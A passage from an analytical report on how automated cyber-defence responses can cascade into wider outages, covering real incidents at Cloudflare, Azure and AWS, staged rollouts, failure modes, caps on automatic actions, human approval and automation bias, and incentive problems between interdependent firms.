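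Suppose the supervisor applied such a rule to the network with ten large providers, accepting only a branching ratio (R) below one. With q at 20%, no provider could have more than 14 links, so about 74 providers would have to replace the ten. They would also have to run different software, or one faulty update could stop them all. Halving the size of each of the ten providers would reduce R only from 5.55 to about 2.9. The supervisor could instead keep the network's structure and require safeguards on each link strong enough to reduce q from 20% to below 3.6%.

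The supervisor may not have powers this broad. Svindland and Voß note that the European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers the security of important digital systems, applies mainly to medium and large organisations. Cutting links can also do harm, since extra connections in an electricity grid may make it more resilient.

The European Systemic Risk Board's approach relies less on calculation. In the four-phase model described earlier, Ros maps the amplifiers that can enlarge a shock and the operational, financial and confidence channels through which it can spread. In these terms, the shock in the bank-payments study is the bank's inability to send payments, the shortage of reserves is financial contagion, and banks that hold back payments out of uncertainty show a loss of confidence. Ros argues that a systemic event would need several amplifiers to coincide while the measures meant to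 absorb the shock failed.

Users of the model can ignore an incident's cause and look only at its effects, so they can apply it to a mistaken defence as well as an attack. Ros says measuring the impact is still mainly a matter of judgement, and also cautions against concentrating on the most common weaknesses. Fourteen authorities identified 13 weaknesses that were widespread in finance, but there was no evidence that any one was more likely than the others to lead to a systemic event.

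### What the models lack

All these methods need data on who depends on whom, and the existing data are limited. The data on German funds show whether a fund uses a provider but not how much losing that provider would harm the fund. Eisenbach and colleagues could study shared providers because they had confidential client lists from regulators. Automated defences add links that an outsourcing register would probably miss, such as a subscription to a blocklist or a rule that disconnects a partner when the partner's security rating falls.

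Trigger thresholds are even harder to observe. Even with a full year of payments data, Eisenbach and colleagues could not see the level of reserves at which a bank would consider itself in trouble. System-wide failures are too rare to provide the missing evidence. If there had been none in ten years, the annual chance could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend testing a range of assumed values rather than relying on one estimate. They also warn that a shared fault, contagion and agents copying one another can all produce the same clusters of failures, so overall totals are not enough to identify the cause.

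The third gap is that most of these models fix defenders' reactions in advance, even though reactions can limit a failure, as when customers route around a broken provider, or enlarge it, as when banks hoard cash. Attackers also react, which is why coordinated defences backfired in Curzel and Gribaudo's simulated building. Automated reactions should be easier to predict than human ones because someone has written down the conditions that trigger them, but each organisation keeps those conditions private.

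Experiments could supply some of the missing numbers, as Galloway and colleagues' traceable files did for security vendors. Several organisations could connect test copies of their systems, run their real playbooks on them and introduce one false alarm. They could then estimate q for that alarm, without interrupting anyone's service, by counting how many other playbooks responded, and to what.

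## Technical limits on how far a response can reach

Operators can limit the damage from a mistaken response without knowing exactly how likely it is to spread. Staged rollouts and diverse suppliers mainly interrupt common-mode failures, segmentation interrupts contagion, and caps on automatic actions slow feedback. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually reduced speed or the need for spare capacity, and several give attackers something new to exploit.

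### Staged rollout

A staged rollout extends a release to more machines only while health checks pass. It interrupts a common-mode failure because most machines still have the old version when the fault appears. After its two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare began a reform programme called Code Orange: Fail Small, which it reported complete on 1 May 2026.

The programme took a method that Cloudflare already used for program code and extended it to settings. The team that owns a service specifies which measurements indicate a failure, how quickly the release widens, and what to do if something goes wrong. Software follows this plan and restores the old version if a check fails. Some teams set strict limits on errors and accept that the software will sometimes reverse a harmless change.

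Cloudflare's teams could already release settings gradually, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many settings still went everywhere at once. Cloudflare therefore built Snapstone, which packages a settings change and releases it gradually with health checks. A package can contain a data file, like the one behind the November 2025 outage, or a single switch, like the one behind the December outage. Engineers who find another dangerous kind of setting can add it to Snapstone without building a new release process.

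Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's servers, has one copy only for free customers, which receives new versions first. Staged releases can be frequent. Cloudflare began more than 50 releases of Workers in one week, but they often overlapped, which can make it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

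Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The prediction is plausible because that fault crashed servers as soon as they loaded the file. A fault that crashes few machines can pass through an early stage unnoticed. If the first stage contains 1,000 machines and a fault crashes one machine in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that no machine in that stage crashes. If the update then went to 8.5 million machines, as many as crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, about 1,700 would crash.

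Health checks for automated responses also need to detect more than crashes, because content that wrongly isolates machines may not crash anything. CrowdStrike now holds new detection content at each stage for monitoring, and looks for spikes in false positives as well as crashes and slow performance.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes a security system that can first run a new detector on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. This "shadow" mode can reveal false positives before they block anyone. But like the rule behind Cloudflare's outage in July 2019, a detector in shadow mode still uses the production system's resources unless it runs on separate machines.

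### A fault that passed every stage

On 29 October 2025, a faulty change passed every stage of a rollout on Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites, and disrupted all the applications that used the network. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that each server reported success once it had loaded the new settings, and only later cleared the old ones from memory. The fault appeared during this cleanup, after the health checks had passed.

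The rollout appeared to have succeeded, so the software also saved the harmful settings as its "last known good" copy, which it would normally use to undo a bad change. A single misleading health check had therefore made both the staged rollout and the rollback ineffective. The main process on each server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' settings, which took about four and a half hours.

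Earlier that month, the checks had blocked a harmful change involving a different fault, but engineers then bypassed them during a manual clean-up, which let the change through. The resulting outage on 9 October mainly affected Europe and Africa.

Microsoft has since made servers finish processing new settings before they report success, so a fault of this kind should appear within ten seconds. It also planned a separate process on each server, the "Food Taster", which loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. If the Food Taster crashes, the rest of the server keeps using the old settings.

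These precautions slowed the rollout of customers' changes to Front Door. Before the outages, changes reached the whole network in five to ten minutes, but by December 2025 they took about 45. A customer who added a firewall rule during an attack would have had to wait that long for protection everywhere. Microsoft hoped to return to nearly the old speed once the Food Taster was in place. Microsoft releases shared security data, such as signatures of known attacks, even more slowly, with more than 12 hours of monitoring.

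### When a delay is worthwhile

Whether to delay an update depends on the risk of installing it and the risk of remaining exposed. Let p be the chance that the update is bad, h the hourly chance that attackers exploit the hole it would close, and t the delay in hours. A delay is worthwhile when

p × outage loss > h × t × breach loss.

Suppose a company would lose $5 million in an outage and $20 million in a breach. It receives a routine update with a 0.2% chance of causing an outage, so the expected outage loss is $10,000. If the hourly chance of exploitation is one in a million, waiting 24 hours adds an expected breach loss of only $480. The company should wait, since the expected breach loss would take 500 hours to reach $10,000.

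Now suppose attackers are already using the hole, and the hourly chance of exploitation is one in a thousand. The vendor has rushed the patch, so its chance of causing an outage is 1%. The expected loss is $50,000 if the company installs the patch immediately and $480,000 if it waits 24 hours. The company should not wait a day, but a delay of up to two and a half hours could be worthwhile if it were long enough to reveal a fault.

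The formula simplifies one that Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. In their version, the chance of a bad patch falls over time as other users try it, while the chance of a breach rises. They examined 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors had later revised or withdrawn 20. Half of the problems took more than 17 days to appear. A one-day delay would catch an immediate crash like CrowdStrike's, but would have missed most of these faults. The left side of the formula should therefore include only faults that the delay would reveal.

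Delaying also works only if somebody else installs the update first. Beattie and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. Such delays are now a standard option in some tools, and *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes organisations waiting between a day and several weeks so that the vendor can correct a bad release. A vendor can keep everyone from waiting by staging the rollout and choosing who gets the update first. Cloudflare often starts with its free customers, who take more of the risk in exchange for a free service.

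Releasing a patch can also raise the hourly chance of exploitation, because attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to find the hole. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this using a panel's estimates of how often an AI model would succeed at each task per round of work. With the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker would need about 14 rounds on average to find and exploit a hole independently, but about seven by studying the patch. These figures are based on estimates, not test results, but they suggest why a delay that was safe before a patch's release may not be safe afterwards.

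Some organisations have little choice about the delay. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites guidance that patching medical devices can take three months. The guidance came from NHS Digital, which ran technology services for England's health system. Even at the low rate in the routine example, the expected breach loss over three months of exposure would be about $43,000, more than four times the expected outage loss. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organisations to measure how long they take to patch every affected machine, and to distinguish essential safeguards from bureaucratic delay.

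The pattern of delays matters, not just their average length. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (Omelchenko, 2026) compared schedules that all took an average of 30 days to install a fix. In its model, a defence has a limited capacity to absorb pressure from attackers before small setbacks begin to grow. Monthly releases used up about 5% of the capacity available with continuous patching, and two-monthly releases about 17%. Dividing a monthly release into stages did not recover the loss, and staggering groups of machines could help or hurt when the defence was near its limit. The inputs were invented, so the percentages illustrate the effect but do not measure it in real organisations.

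Finally, the formula compares average losses and does not account for whether they occur together. A bad update would hit all of a vendor's customers at once, whereas breaches might be spread over months, which can justify a longer delay than the formula gives. A shorter delay can be justified if a fast-spreading attack could use the hole to reach every customer before the update does.

### What a broken defence should do

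Even a well-tested defence can fail, so its designers have to decide what happens to the system behind it when it does. A defence that fails open lets traffic through, one that fails closed stops it, and one that fails stale keeps using the last good settings. The right choice can keep the failure from spreading to services that depend on the defence.

| System | Fail open | Fail closed | Fail stale |
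|---|---|---|---|
| Web firewall | Visitors and attackers both get through | The website becomes unreachable | Old rules still work, but new attacks may get through |
| Login service | Anyone may be able to enter | Nobody can log in, including repair staff | Recent permissions still work, including some that should have ended |
| Security filter for an industrial controller, a computer that runs machinery | Forged commands may reach the machinery | Operators may lose remote control | The last list of allowed commands still applies, but may not suit an emergency |

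Fail stale is often a sensible first choice. Cloudflare adopted it wherever possible in its reform programme, and otherwise chose fail open or fail closed depending on the service. For a news website's firewall, failing open is usually better than going offline, but a bank may prefer to fail closed for money transfers.

A filter that fails open must let traffic through and also avoid giving it a score that makes other systems block it. In November 2025, Cloudflare's old proxy gave visitors a bot score of zero, which led customers' rules to block real people. A neutral score would have prevented this.

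A login service should rarely fail open, so it needs an emergency route for authorised staff. Before the reforms, only a few people at Cloudflare had such access, and it worked with few tools. In both 2025 outages, the company's own security systems kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it on 7 April 2026. Attackers may also try to break in through this backup access.

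An industrial controller that fails stale, holding its last setting, can still be dangerous if conditions change. A pump that continues at its last speed may overflow a tank. Such systems therefore need local controls that keep working without the security filter. They also need a safe state that suits the machinery, because stopping is safe for many conveyor belts but not for a cooling system.

A fallback may also fail to start if the system it bypasses gives invalid answers instead of no answer. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* describes an October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS had programmed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system did not respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid answers that did not trigger the bypass, so the support site blocked legitimate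 users.

Fail stale depends on having a good copy of the settings that the machine can use. Azure Front Door had overwritten its good copy before the servers crashed. Newly installed software may also need settings that no older copy contains. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that on 30 September 2026 some upgraded network gateways could not retrieve the settings they needed.

Attackers can exploit any predictable behaviour. They might flood a fail-open firewall until it breaks, or cut off a fail-stale defence from new rules and then use an attack that the old rules miss. Breaking a fail-closed login service locks everyone out.

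### Caps on automatic actions

A cap limits what software can do before someone intervenes. It can slow a feedback loop or reduce the number of machines a common fault affects. AWS's October 2025 outage is evidence of what can happen without one, although the software involved managed traffic and was not a security product.

AWS's load balancers spread traffic among servers, check their health and remove any that seem to have failed. During the outage, AWS brought new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers repeatedly failed and then passed their checks. These changes overloaded the checking system, which delayed further checks and led the software to remove more capacity. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Pacific time, but engineers did not switch off the automatic removals until 9:36. AWS then began adding a "velocity control" that limits how much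 capacity one load balancer can remove.

A security team could also cap how many machines its software isolates each hour. Suppose a faulty detector would isolate 1,000 machines an hour and staff need two hours to stop it. A cap of 50 an hour would reduce the number of isolated machines from 2,000 to 100. But if real ransomware were infecting 400 machines an hour, the same cap would leave most of them connected. An attacker could also trigger false alarms on 50 unimportant laptops, then attack a server once the software had reached its cap. Separate caps for laptops and servers would make this harder, as would alerting a person when either cap was reached.

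Automatic expiry limits how long a mistaken block lasts. In the earlier example of a company that blocked the source of every alarm for an hour, about 420 blocks were in force at any moment. If each had lasted a day, there would have been about 10,000. But an attacker can wait for a block to expire and try again. Defenders can lengthen the block after each repeat, but this would also lengthen it for people who share the attacker's address. Expiry also does not end a feedback loop if the conditions that caused the block remain.

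Protected lists name machines or accounts that automated response software must not isolate or lock. A hospital might list the server that holds its allergy records. The list prevents the most damaging mistakes, but an attacker who obtains it learns which machines are both valuable and exempt. The attacker could then use a compromised machine on the list as a base for attacking others. A middle option is to allow milder actions on protected machines, such as blocking new outgoing connections while keeping existing services running.

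Attackers might try to trigger rollback, which undoes a harmful change. Suppose new detection content recognises an attacker's method. The attacker opens a free account to join the first stage of the rollout, then sends traffic that makes machines with the new content malfunction. The health checks fail, and the software restores the old content, which does not recognise the method. Engineers could guard against this by comparing several groups of customers before reversing a security update, though a harmful update would then stay in place longer.

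These ways of exploiting caps are hypothetical, but rollback has already proved difficult for other reasons. During the October 2025 Azure outage, Microsoft had to restore settings gradually to avoid overloading returning servers, according to The Stack. Emergency controls also need testing in every situation where staff might use them, since a kill switch set off Cloudflare's outage in December 2025.

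### Holding back a response

The safest response is sometimes to do nothing for a while, which *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) calls response suppression. The paper compares this to the way an antelope's immune system suppresses its response to infection while the animal flees a lion, because escape is more urgent. Similarly, a ship might keep an important radar running even though attackers have probably compromised it. While a response is suppressed, it cannot spread harm through any of the routes to a wider failure.

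Suppose a warship's radar has a 90% chance of being compromised, and restarting it takes five minutes. In combat, five minutes without radar would cause a loss of 100 on some scale, and leaving an attacker inside for those five minutes would cause a loss of 20. The expected loss from waiting is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than 100, so the crew should keep the radar running. In harbour, the loss from five minutes without radar might be only 1, so the crew should restart it immediately, even though the probability of compromise is the same.

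Finner and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, illustrate a mild form of this idea with OpPic, a demonstration program for steering a vehicle. OpPic has a full-featured primary display and a simpler alternate, and it periodically restarts each from a clean copy to remove any hidden malicious software. It can restart the alternate while the user relies on the primary, but postpones the restart if the user has switched to the alternate. Before it restarts the primary, a countdown gives the user time to switch or to ask for a delay.

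Each rule in OpPic contains an event, a condition and an action, so designers can add a condition about how people are using the system. Finner and colleagues demonstrate how to build such a rule but do not report tests against attackers. An attacker might avoid a response by waiting for a critical moment or faking one. Designers could therefore limit how long a rule can suppress a response, and Finner and colleagues note that restarts cannot be postponed indefinitely.

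### Segmentation and diverse suppliers

Segmentation can interrupt contagion, and it can also limit a common-mode failure if each segment receives updates separately. Cloudflare's separate copies of Workers do both. Microsoft has moved some of its critical services to a separate Front Door fleet that uses day-old settings, so a fault that appears within a day should not reach both fleets. However, urgent changes also arrive a day late unless engineers bypass the delay.

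Finner and colleagues propose segmentation that changes with risk, so that systems normally exchange data freely but close some connections when the danger rises. They also suggest letting customers of a failed service move to another supplier, as when a mobile network takes on a competitor's customers during a long outage. Switching requires common standards and spare capacity. If two equal networks each run at 60% of capacity, the failure of one would push demand on the other to 120%. Both must stay below 50%, or the transferred customers would overload the second network and cause it to fail too.

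Using different suppliers interrupts common-mode failure more directly, because a faulty update from one should not affect the other's products. The main objection is that diversity adds complexity and gives attackers more ways in. Suppose that attackers have an independent 2% chance each year of breaking in through each supplier's product. Using two suppliers instead of one raises the chance of a break-in through at least one product from 2% to nearly 4%, but lowers the chance that every product is breached from 2% to 0.04%.

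Segmentation determines whether this is an improvement. If the two halves of the organisation are well separated, a total compromise becomes 50 times less likely. But if an attacker who enters either half can reach everything, a total compromise becomes almost twice as likely. Diversity therefore protects more reliably against faulty updates than against attackers, because attackers can move from one product to another and faulty updates do not.

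The outages of 2025 support both sides of this argument. Cloudflare ran two versions of its proxy, which limited the damage in both of its outages but also gave it two sets of faults. At Azure Front Door, a sequence of changes across two versions of the control software produced the harmful settings of 29 October.

Extra copies can also interfere with each other when they run the same software. AWS ran three independent copies of a program that updated the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database service, so that one could continue if another failed. On 19 October 2025, a delayed copy replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB with no addresses and started the October outage.

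### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Cloudflare's reform programme, which was meant to prevent outages, contributed to one on 20 February 2026, when new automation disconnected some customers that used their own internet addresses with Cloudflare's services. Cloudflare announces blocks of these addresses, called prefixes, to the rest of the internet so that traffic can reach the customers.

Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes, and employees used to do this by hand. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain that engineers wrote a task to regularly request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion and remove them. The task was part of a programme to replace risky manual work with safer automation. Its request included the label for this list but no value. The server treated this as if the label were missing and returned all the customers' prefixes,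 which the task then began to delete.

Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, observed that a team trying to make changes less risky had run into a previously unknown bug. Cloudflare's engineers had tested how customers would remove their own prefixes, but not what the task would do by itself. The test data was also too unlike real conditions to reveal the bug.

The task started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes. It worked through them in turn, which limited the damage much as a staged rollout would have, but no health check was in place to stop it. At the same rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in about another two and a half hours.

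Stopping the task did not restore the prefixes. Some customers could announce theirs again from Cloudflare's control panel, and engineers restored about 800 prefixes around 20:20. For about 300 others, the task had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to send these settings to every server again and finished at 23:03, more than five hours after the outage began.

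Rollback was slow because the same database held both the settings customers had chosen and those in operation. Cloudflare was already building a system to save and restore known good versions, but had not yet deployed it. The outage is therefore evidence about the order of the reforms more than about their value, because the company automated a dangerous action before it had finished the controls that could stop and reverse it.

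Tuber and Trumic describe plans for a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too quickly or affect too many customers. A cap of 20 withdrawals an hour, for example, would have limited the damage to about 17 prefixes in the same 50 minutes. But engineers might have taken longer to notice the smaller number of withdrawals. They began investigating in February because one of Cloudflare's own websites had failed, and a slower task might not have reached that website for many hours.

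The circuit breaker could also stop a legitimate emergency action. If many customers with their own prefixes tried to leave Cloudflare during an outage, as some did in November 2025, the sudden withdrawals could look like another runaway task, and the breaker might keep those customers on a failing network.

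## Who may authorise a response and who answers for the harm

A circuit breaker can halt a run of automatic changes, but a person must then decide whether to let them continue. Before any response begins, organisations must also decide whether to let software act alone, have a person approve each action, or require approval only for specified actions. That choice affects who answers for the harm when an action goes wrong.

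### The case for acting without approval

The argument for removing human approval has three premises: attacks move faster than people can decide, delay does more harm than mistakes, and staff can undo the mistakes.

Recent figures support the claim about speed for some attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to others. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In August, CrowdStrike described another case, in which a group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

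Criminals who specialise in breaking into networks often pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) put the median time before this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This figure does not show how soon the damage begins, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Only 9% of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, involved a hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The median time that intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributed largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers. Spending ten minutes on approval matters little when an intruder has already been inside for two weeks.

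The automatic response at QNET took 128 seconds, which would have been quick enough to interrupt the five-minute theft but not the 27-second breakout. An analyst who decided within ten minutes would also have stopped an attack of average speed, although the average does not show how many attacks are much faster. People have longer to decide about patches. CrowdStrike found that attackers linked to China used critical flaws within 24 hours of demonstration code being published, which leaves time for a person to approve a patch, though not to test it thoroughly. Speed is therefore a better argument for automatic isolation than for automatic patching.

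Whether delay costs more than mistakes depends on what the software would disconnect. Suppose that 1% of a detector's alarms are real, that a real attack has a 10% chance of spreading during a ten-minute wait for approval, and that the spread would cost $2 million. Waiting costs an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $2,000 per alarm. If wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $200, mistakes from acting at once cost an average of $198 per alarm, so the software should not wait. If wrongly isolating a payments server costs the company and its customers $1 million, that average rises to $990,000, and the software should ask first. This assumes that the approver always decides correctly.

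The claim that staff can undo mistakes is the weakest. Software can lift a block or reconnect a machine in seconds, but it cannot restore a file it has permanently deleted, and a company that revokes a certificate usually has to issue a new one to everyone who relied on it. Even a reversible action can disable the means of reversing it. Forscey and colleagues report that during Facebook's six-hour outage in 2021, the network failure kept staff from reaching the affected systems, even in person. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty content did not fix the computers that had already crashed.

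The three premises are most plausible together for actions like isolating a single workstation for an hour, where attacks can be fast, mistakes do little harm and the action is easy to reverse.

### What a person adds

People can use knowledge that the software lacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study conducted inside a security centre, found that analysts repeatedly gathered the same kinds of evidence, but that the final decision still depended on local knowledge. The assistant built for the study therefore collected evidence and drafted reports, while analysts kept the decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work, partly because people are better at recognising threats unlike any in the training data.

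An organisation can write some local knowledge into its rules, such as which server holds the allergy records, but other facts arise only on the day. An analyst may know that a contractor is testing the backup system that afternoon, or may phone a ward and learn that a surgeon is using a particular computer.

Approval also identifies who made the decision. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that after an automatic isolation, a regulator may ask who disconnected the network and find that nobody acted at that moment. The designers, the vendor, the operator and the owner then share responsibility. But identifying the approver is useful only if that person had a real chance to refuse. An analyst who has 30 seconds and a one-line summary may take the blame for a decision the software had in effect already made.

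### How reviewers treat a machine's recommendation

People who review software recommendations tend to rely on them too much, which is known as automation bias. They may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured both errors in a Microsoft trial of its own product. The 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group worked without them. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each set, one on a harmless email and one on a malicious one.

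When the agent wrongly judged a malicious email safe, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. When the agent wrongly judged an email malicious, 54% of the analysts agreed. But 48% of the control group also judged those emails malicious, so most of these errors probably came from the emails themselves rather than from deference to the agent.

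Bono infers that analysts do not simply accept the agent's alarms, and that they need not review the emails it judges safe because they would mostly agree with it. Analysts who reviewed only the agent's alarms found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdicts caught 54% of the attacks it had missed, and nobody would catch these if people stopped reviewing the emails it judges safe.

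Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 46% of its false alarms and 12% of its correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 proposed automated responses to show roughly what approval could achieve.

| Share of proposed responses that are right | Wrong responses the reviewer stops | Right responses the reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 | 60 |
| 80% | 92 | 96 |
| 99% | 5 | 119 |

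Microsoft gives a precision of 99% for Defender's containment actions. At that precision, the reviewer would stop about 26 justified responses for every mistaken one. Requiring approval would then be worthwhile only if a mistaken response did at least 26 times as much harm as a missed attack, even before counting the delay. That is plausible for a hospital's shared server but not for a laptop. The reviewer's rates come from a timed exercise with emails, and analysts who could investigate a machine might do much better.

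Reviewers might also do worse, because it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who approves ten responses a day at 99% precision would encounter a mistake about once every ten days.

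Evidence of automation bias in other professions is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while right advice corrected a mistake in 29. The errors caused by wrong advice were no more common under time pressure, but they were larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did their real work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used paid online participants with little reason to check the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable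 for the result.

Requests for approval could also add to analysts' alert fatigue. At four minutes each, 120 requests fill an eight-hour shift. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that alert fatigue has already harmed analysts' decisions, but there is less direct evidence of fatigue from approval requests.

Better design can reduce over-reliance on automated recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on a machine when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the recommendation easy to check, but can otherwise increase it. Having analysts judge every alarm for themselves takes time, however, so an organisation can require it only for a small number of important actions.

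### Authority fixed in advance

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that people decide before an incident what the software may do alone and when it needs human approval. They argue that regulation has a "governance latency gap", because safe operation sometimes requires action within milliseconds while authorisation procedures take minutes or longer.

An "autonomy envelope" is a written statement of the actions that software may take without approval, the equipment it must never alter, how long an action may last, and what happens if the software's sensors or limits fail. In an electricity grid, the envelope might let software isolate part of a computer network and filter traffic, but forbid it to change the settings of protection relays, which disconnect faulty equipment.

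An escalation threshold determines when the software must involve a person. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the rule as

t > T, or confidence < τ<sub>C</sub>, or risk > τ<sub>R</sub>, or externality > τ<sub>X</sub>.

Here t is time, confidence is the software's estimate of how likely an attack is, risk is the estimated effect on the operator's own system, and externality is the effect on others. If any of these conditions is true, the software must request authorisation or switch to a more restricted mode.

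In the hospital example, the software might isolate an office computer without approval for up to an hour. If it flags the pharmacy server, which eleven other hospitals also use, the externality threshold is exceeded and it requests approval from the analyst on duty. While it waits, it blocks only new outgoing connections from the server. The fallback for when nobody answers matters as much as the threshold, because at 3 a.m. it may stay in place for hours.

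This arrangement would send reviewers fewer requests, mostly ones where their knowledge of the hospital could change the decision. But the software needs an estimate of the externality to compare with the threshold, and operators often do not know who depends on them. A cruder rule that would be easier to apply is to require approval before the software isolates any server that accepts connections from outside. Operators would also have to test the thresholds. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest measuring how often the software requests approval unnecessarily and how often it fails to request it when it should.

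They add two requirements that involve parties outside the operator's organisation. The software must keep tamper-resistant records that link each event to the data, the assessment, the action, and the versions of the model and rules in use, so that an independent investigator can reconstruct the decision. Such records would have helped in the Entra lockouts, where customers could see that an application had changed an account but not why. Operators should also notify neighbours whom an action may affect, and agree with them beforehand on terms, contacts and acceptable actions. Without such agreements, a country whose grid suffers when a neighbour's software isolates a substation might mistake the action for an attack.

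The proposal is untested, and its main example is a deliberately simplified electricity grid. But it is at least clear who is responsible for the limits, because someone has to write and sign the envelope.

### Harm that monitoring cannot prevent

Even a well-designed envelope may let through an action that nobody can reverse. Nagaraj and Lee extend their proof that detection cannot reduce irreversible harm to systems that monitors can interrupt while they run. If irreversible events occur independently at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a period T is

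1 − e<sup>−ΛT</sup>.

If events happen once per century on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 9.5%. In the model, adding monitors, speeding them up or giving them more power to intervene does not change that chance. Halving the rate by removing dangerous actions from the software's reach lowers it to about 4.9%.

As before, the proof assumes that a monitor learns of the event only after it is complete. It also assumes that the event's rate depends only on which actions are available, so the monitors cannot change that rate while the system is running.

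The assumptions fit some defensive actions well. If software erases the only copy of an encryption key, the data is lost before an alarm can sound. CrowdStrike's faulty content update nearly fit the assumptions for each computer, because detecting a crash could not save the machine that had crashed. A staged release would have protected other machines, but Nagaraj and Lee would count staging as prevention because it changes how the action takes place.

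Under the theorem's definitions, mandatory delays and confirmation steps count as prevention only if they always apply. A rule that a person must always confirm before software deletes a key is prevention, but an approval step that begins only when a monitor detects trouble is not. The theorem is a reason to require human approval before irreversible actions, but not before other actions.

Most attacks and most defensive actions do not meet the assumptions. An attacker usually needs several steps to reach anything valuable, so a defence that interrupts an early step changes the rate of irreversible harm. When software isolates a server, the harm often builds up over time. For such cases, Nagaraj and Lee give a different condition, under which monitoring can work if detection and reaction together take less time than the system takes to leave its safe limits. For example, a hospital pharmacy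 might be able to work from printed records for 30 minutes. If staff notice a wrongful isolation within ten minutes and reverse it in five, patients get their drugs on time. If they check only once an hour, they may be too late, however accurate each check is.

### Why a defender may neglect its neighbours

A company usually bears the cost of its own breach but not of an outage that its defences cause elsewhere. It may therefore act too quickly even when it knows the risk.

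Suppose two firms depend on each other's systems, and each must choose whether its software acts at once or checks with a person first. Checking costs a firm $45,000 a year, mostly because some breaches get worse while staff decide. Acting at once costs it $30,000, but its mistaken blocks cost the other firm $40,000. The table shows the yearly losses in thousands of dollars.

| | Firm B checks first | Firm B acts at once |
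|---|---|---|
| Firm A checks first | A loses 45, B loses 45 | A loses 85, B loses 30 |
| Firm A acts at once | A loses 30, B loses 85 | A loses 70, B loses 70 |

Firms A and B each save $15,000 by acting at once, whatever the other does, so both act at once and lose $70,000 each. If both checked first, each would lose only $45,000. A yearly charge of more than $15,000 for acting at once would lead both to check first. But if each firm's mistaken blocks cost the other only $10,000, each would lose $40,000 when both acted at once, and acting at once would be better for both.

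Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied a related problem in which a firm's precautions are worth less when its neighbours take none. In their example, two airlines each decide whether to pay 185 to screen their own passengers' bags for bombs. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. There is also a 10% chance that an unscreened bag from the other airline destroys the first airline's plane.

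Screening costs each airline 185. It saves an expected 200 if the other airline also screens, but only 180 if the other does not, because a transferred bag might still destroy the plane. The airlines therefore either both screen, or both do nothing and lose an expected 280 each. Both outcomes are stable because neither airline gains by changing its decision alone.

The same problem can arise with safeguards on automated defences. A hospital gains less from testing its own blocking rules if a neighbour's untested rules may cut off the same shared records. The problem grows with the number of firms. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, one insecure machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and ten machines, protection is worth only about 77 to an owner who expects nobody else to invest.

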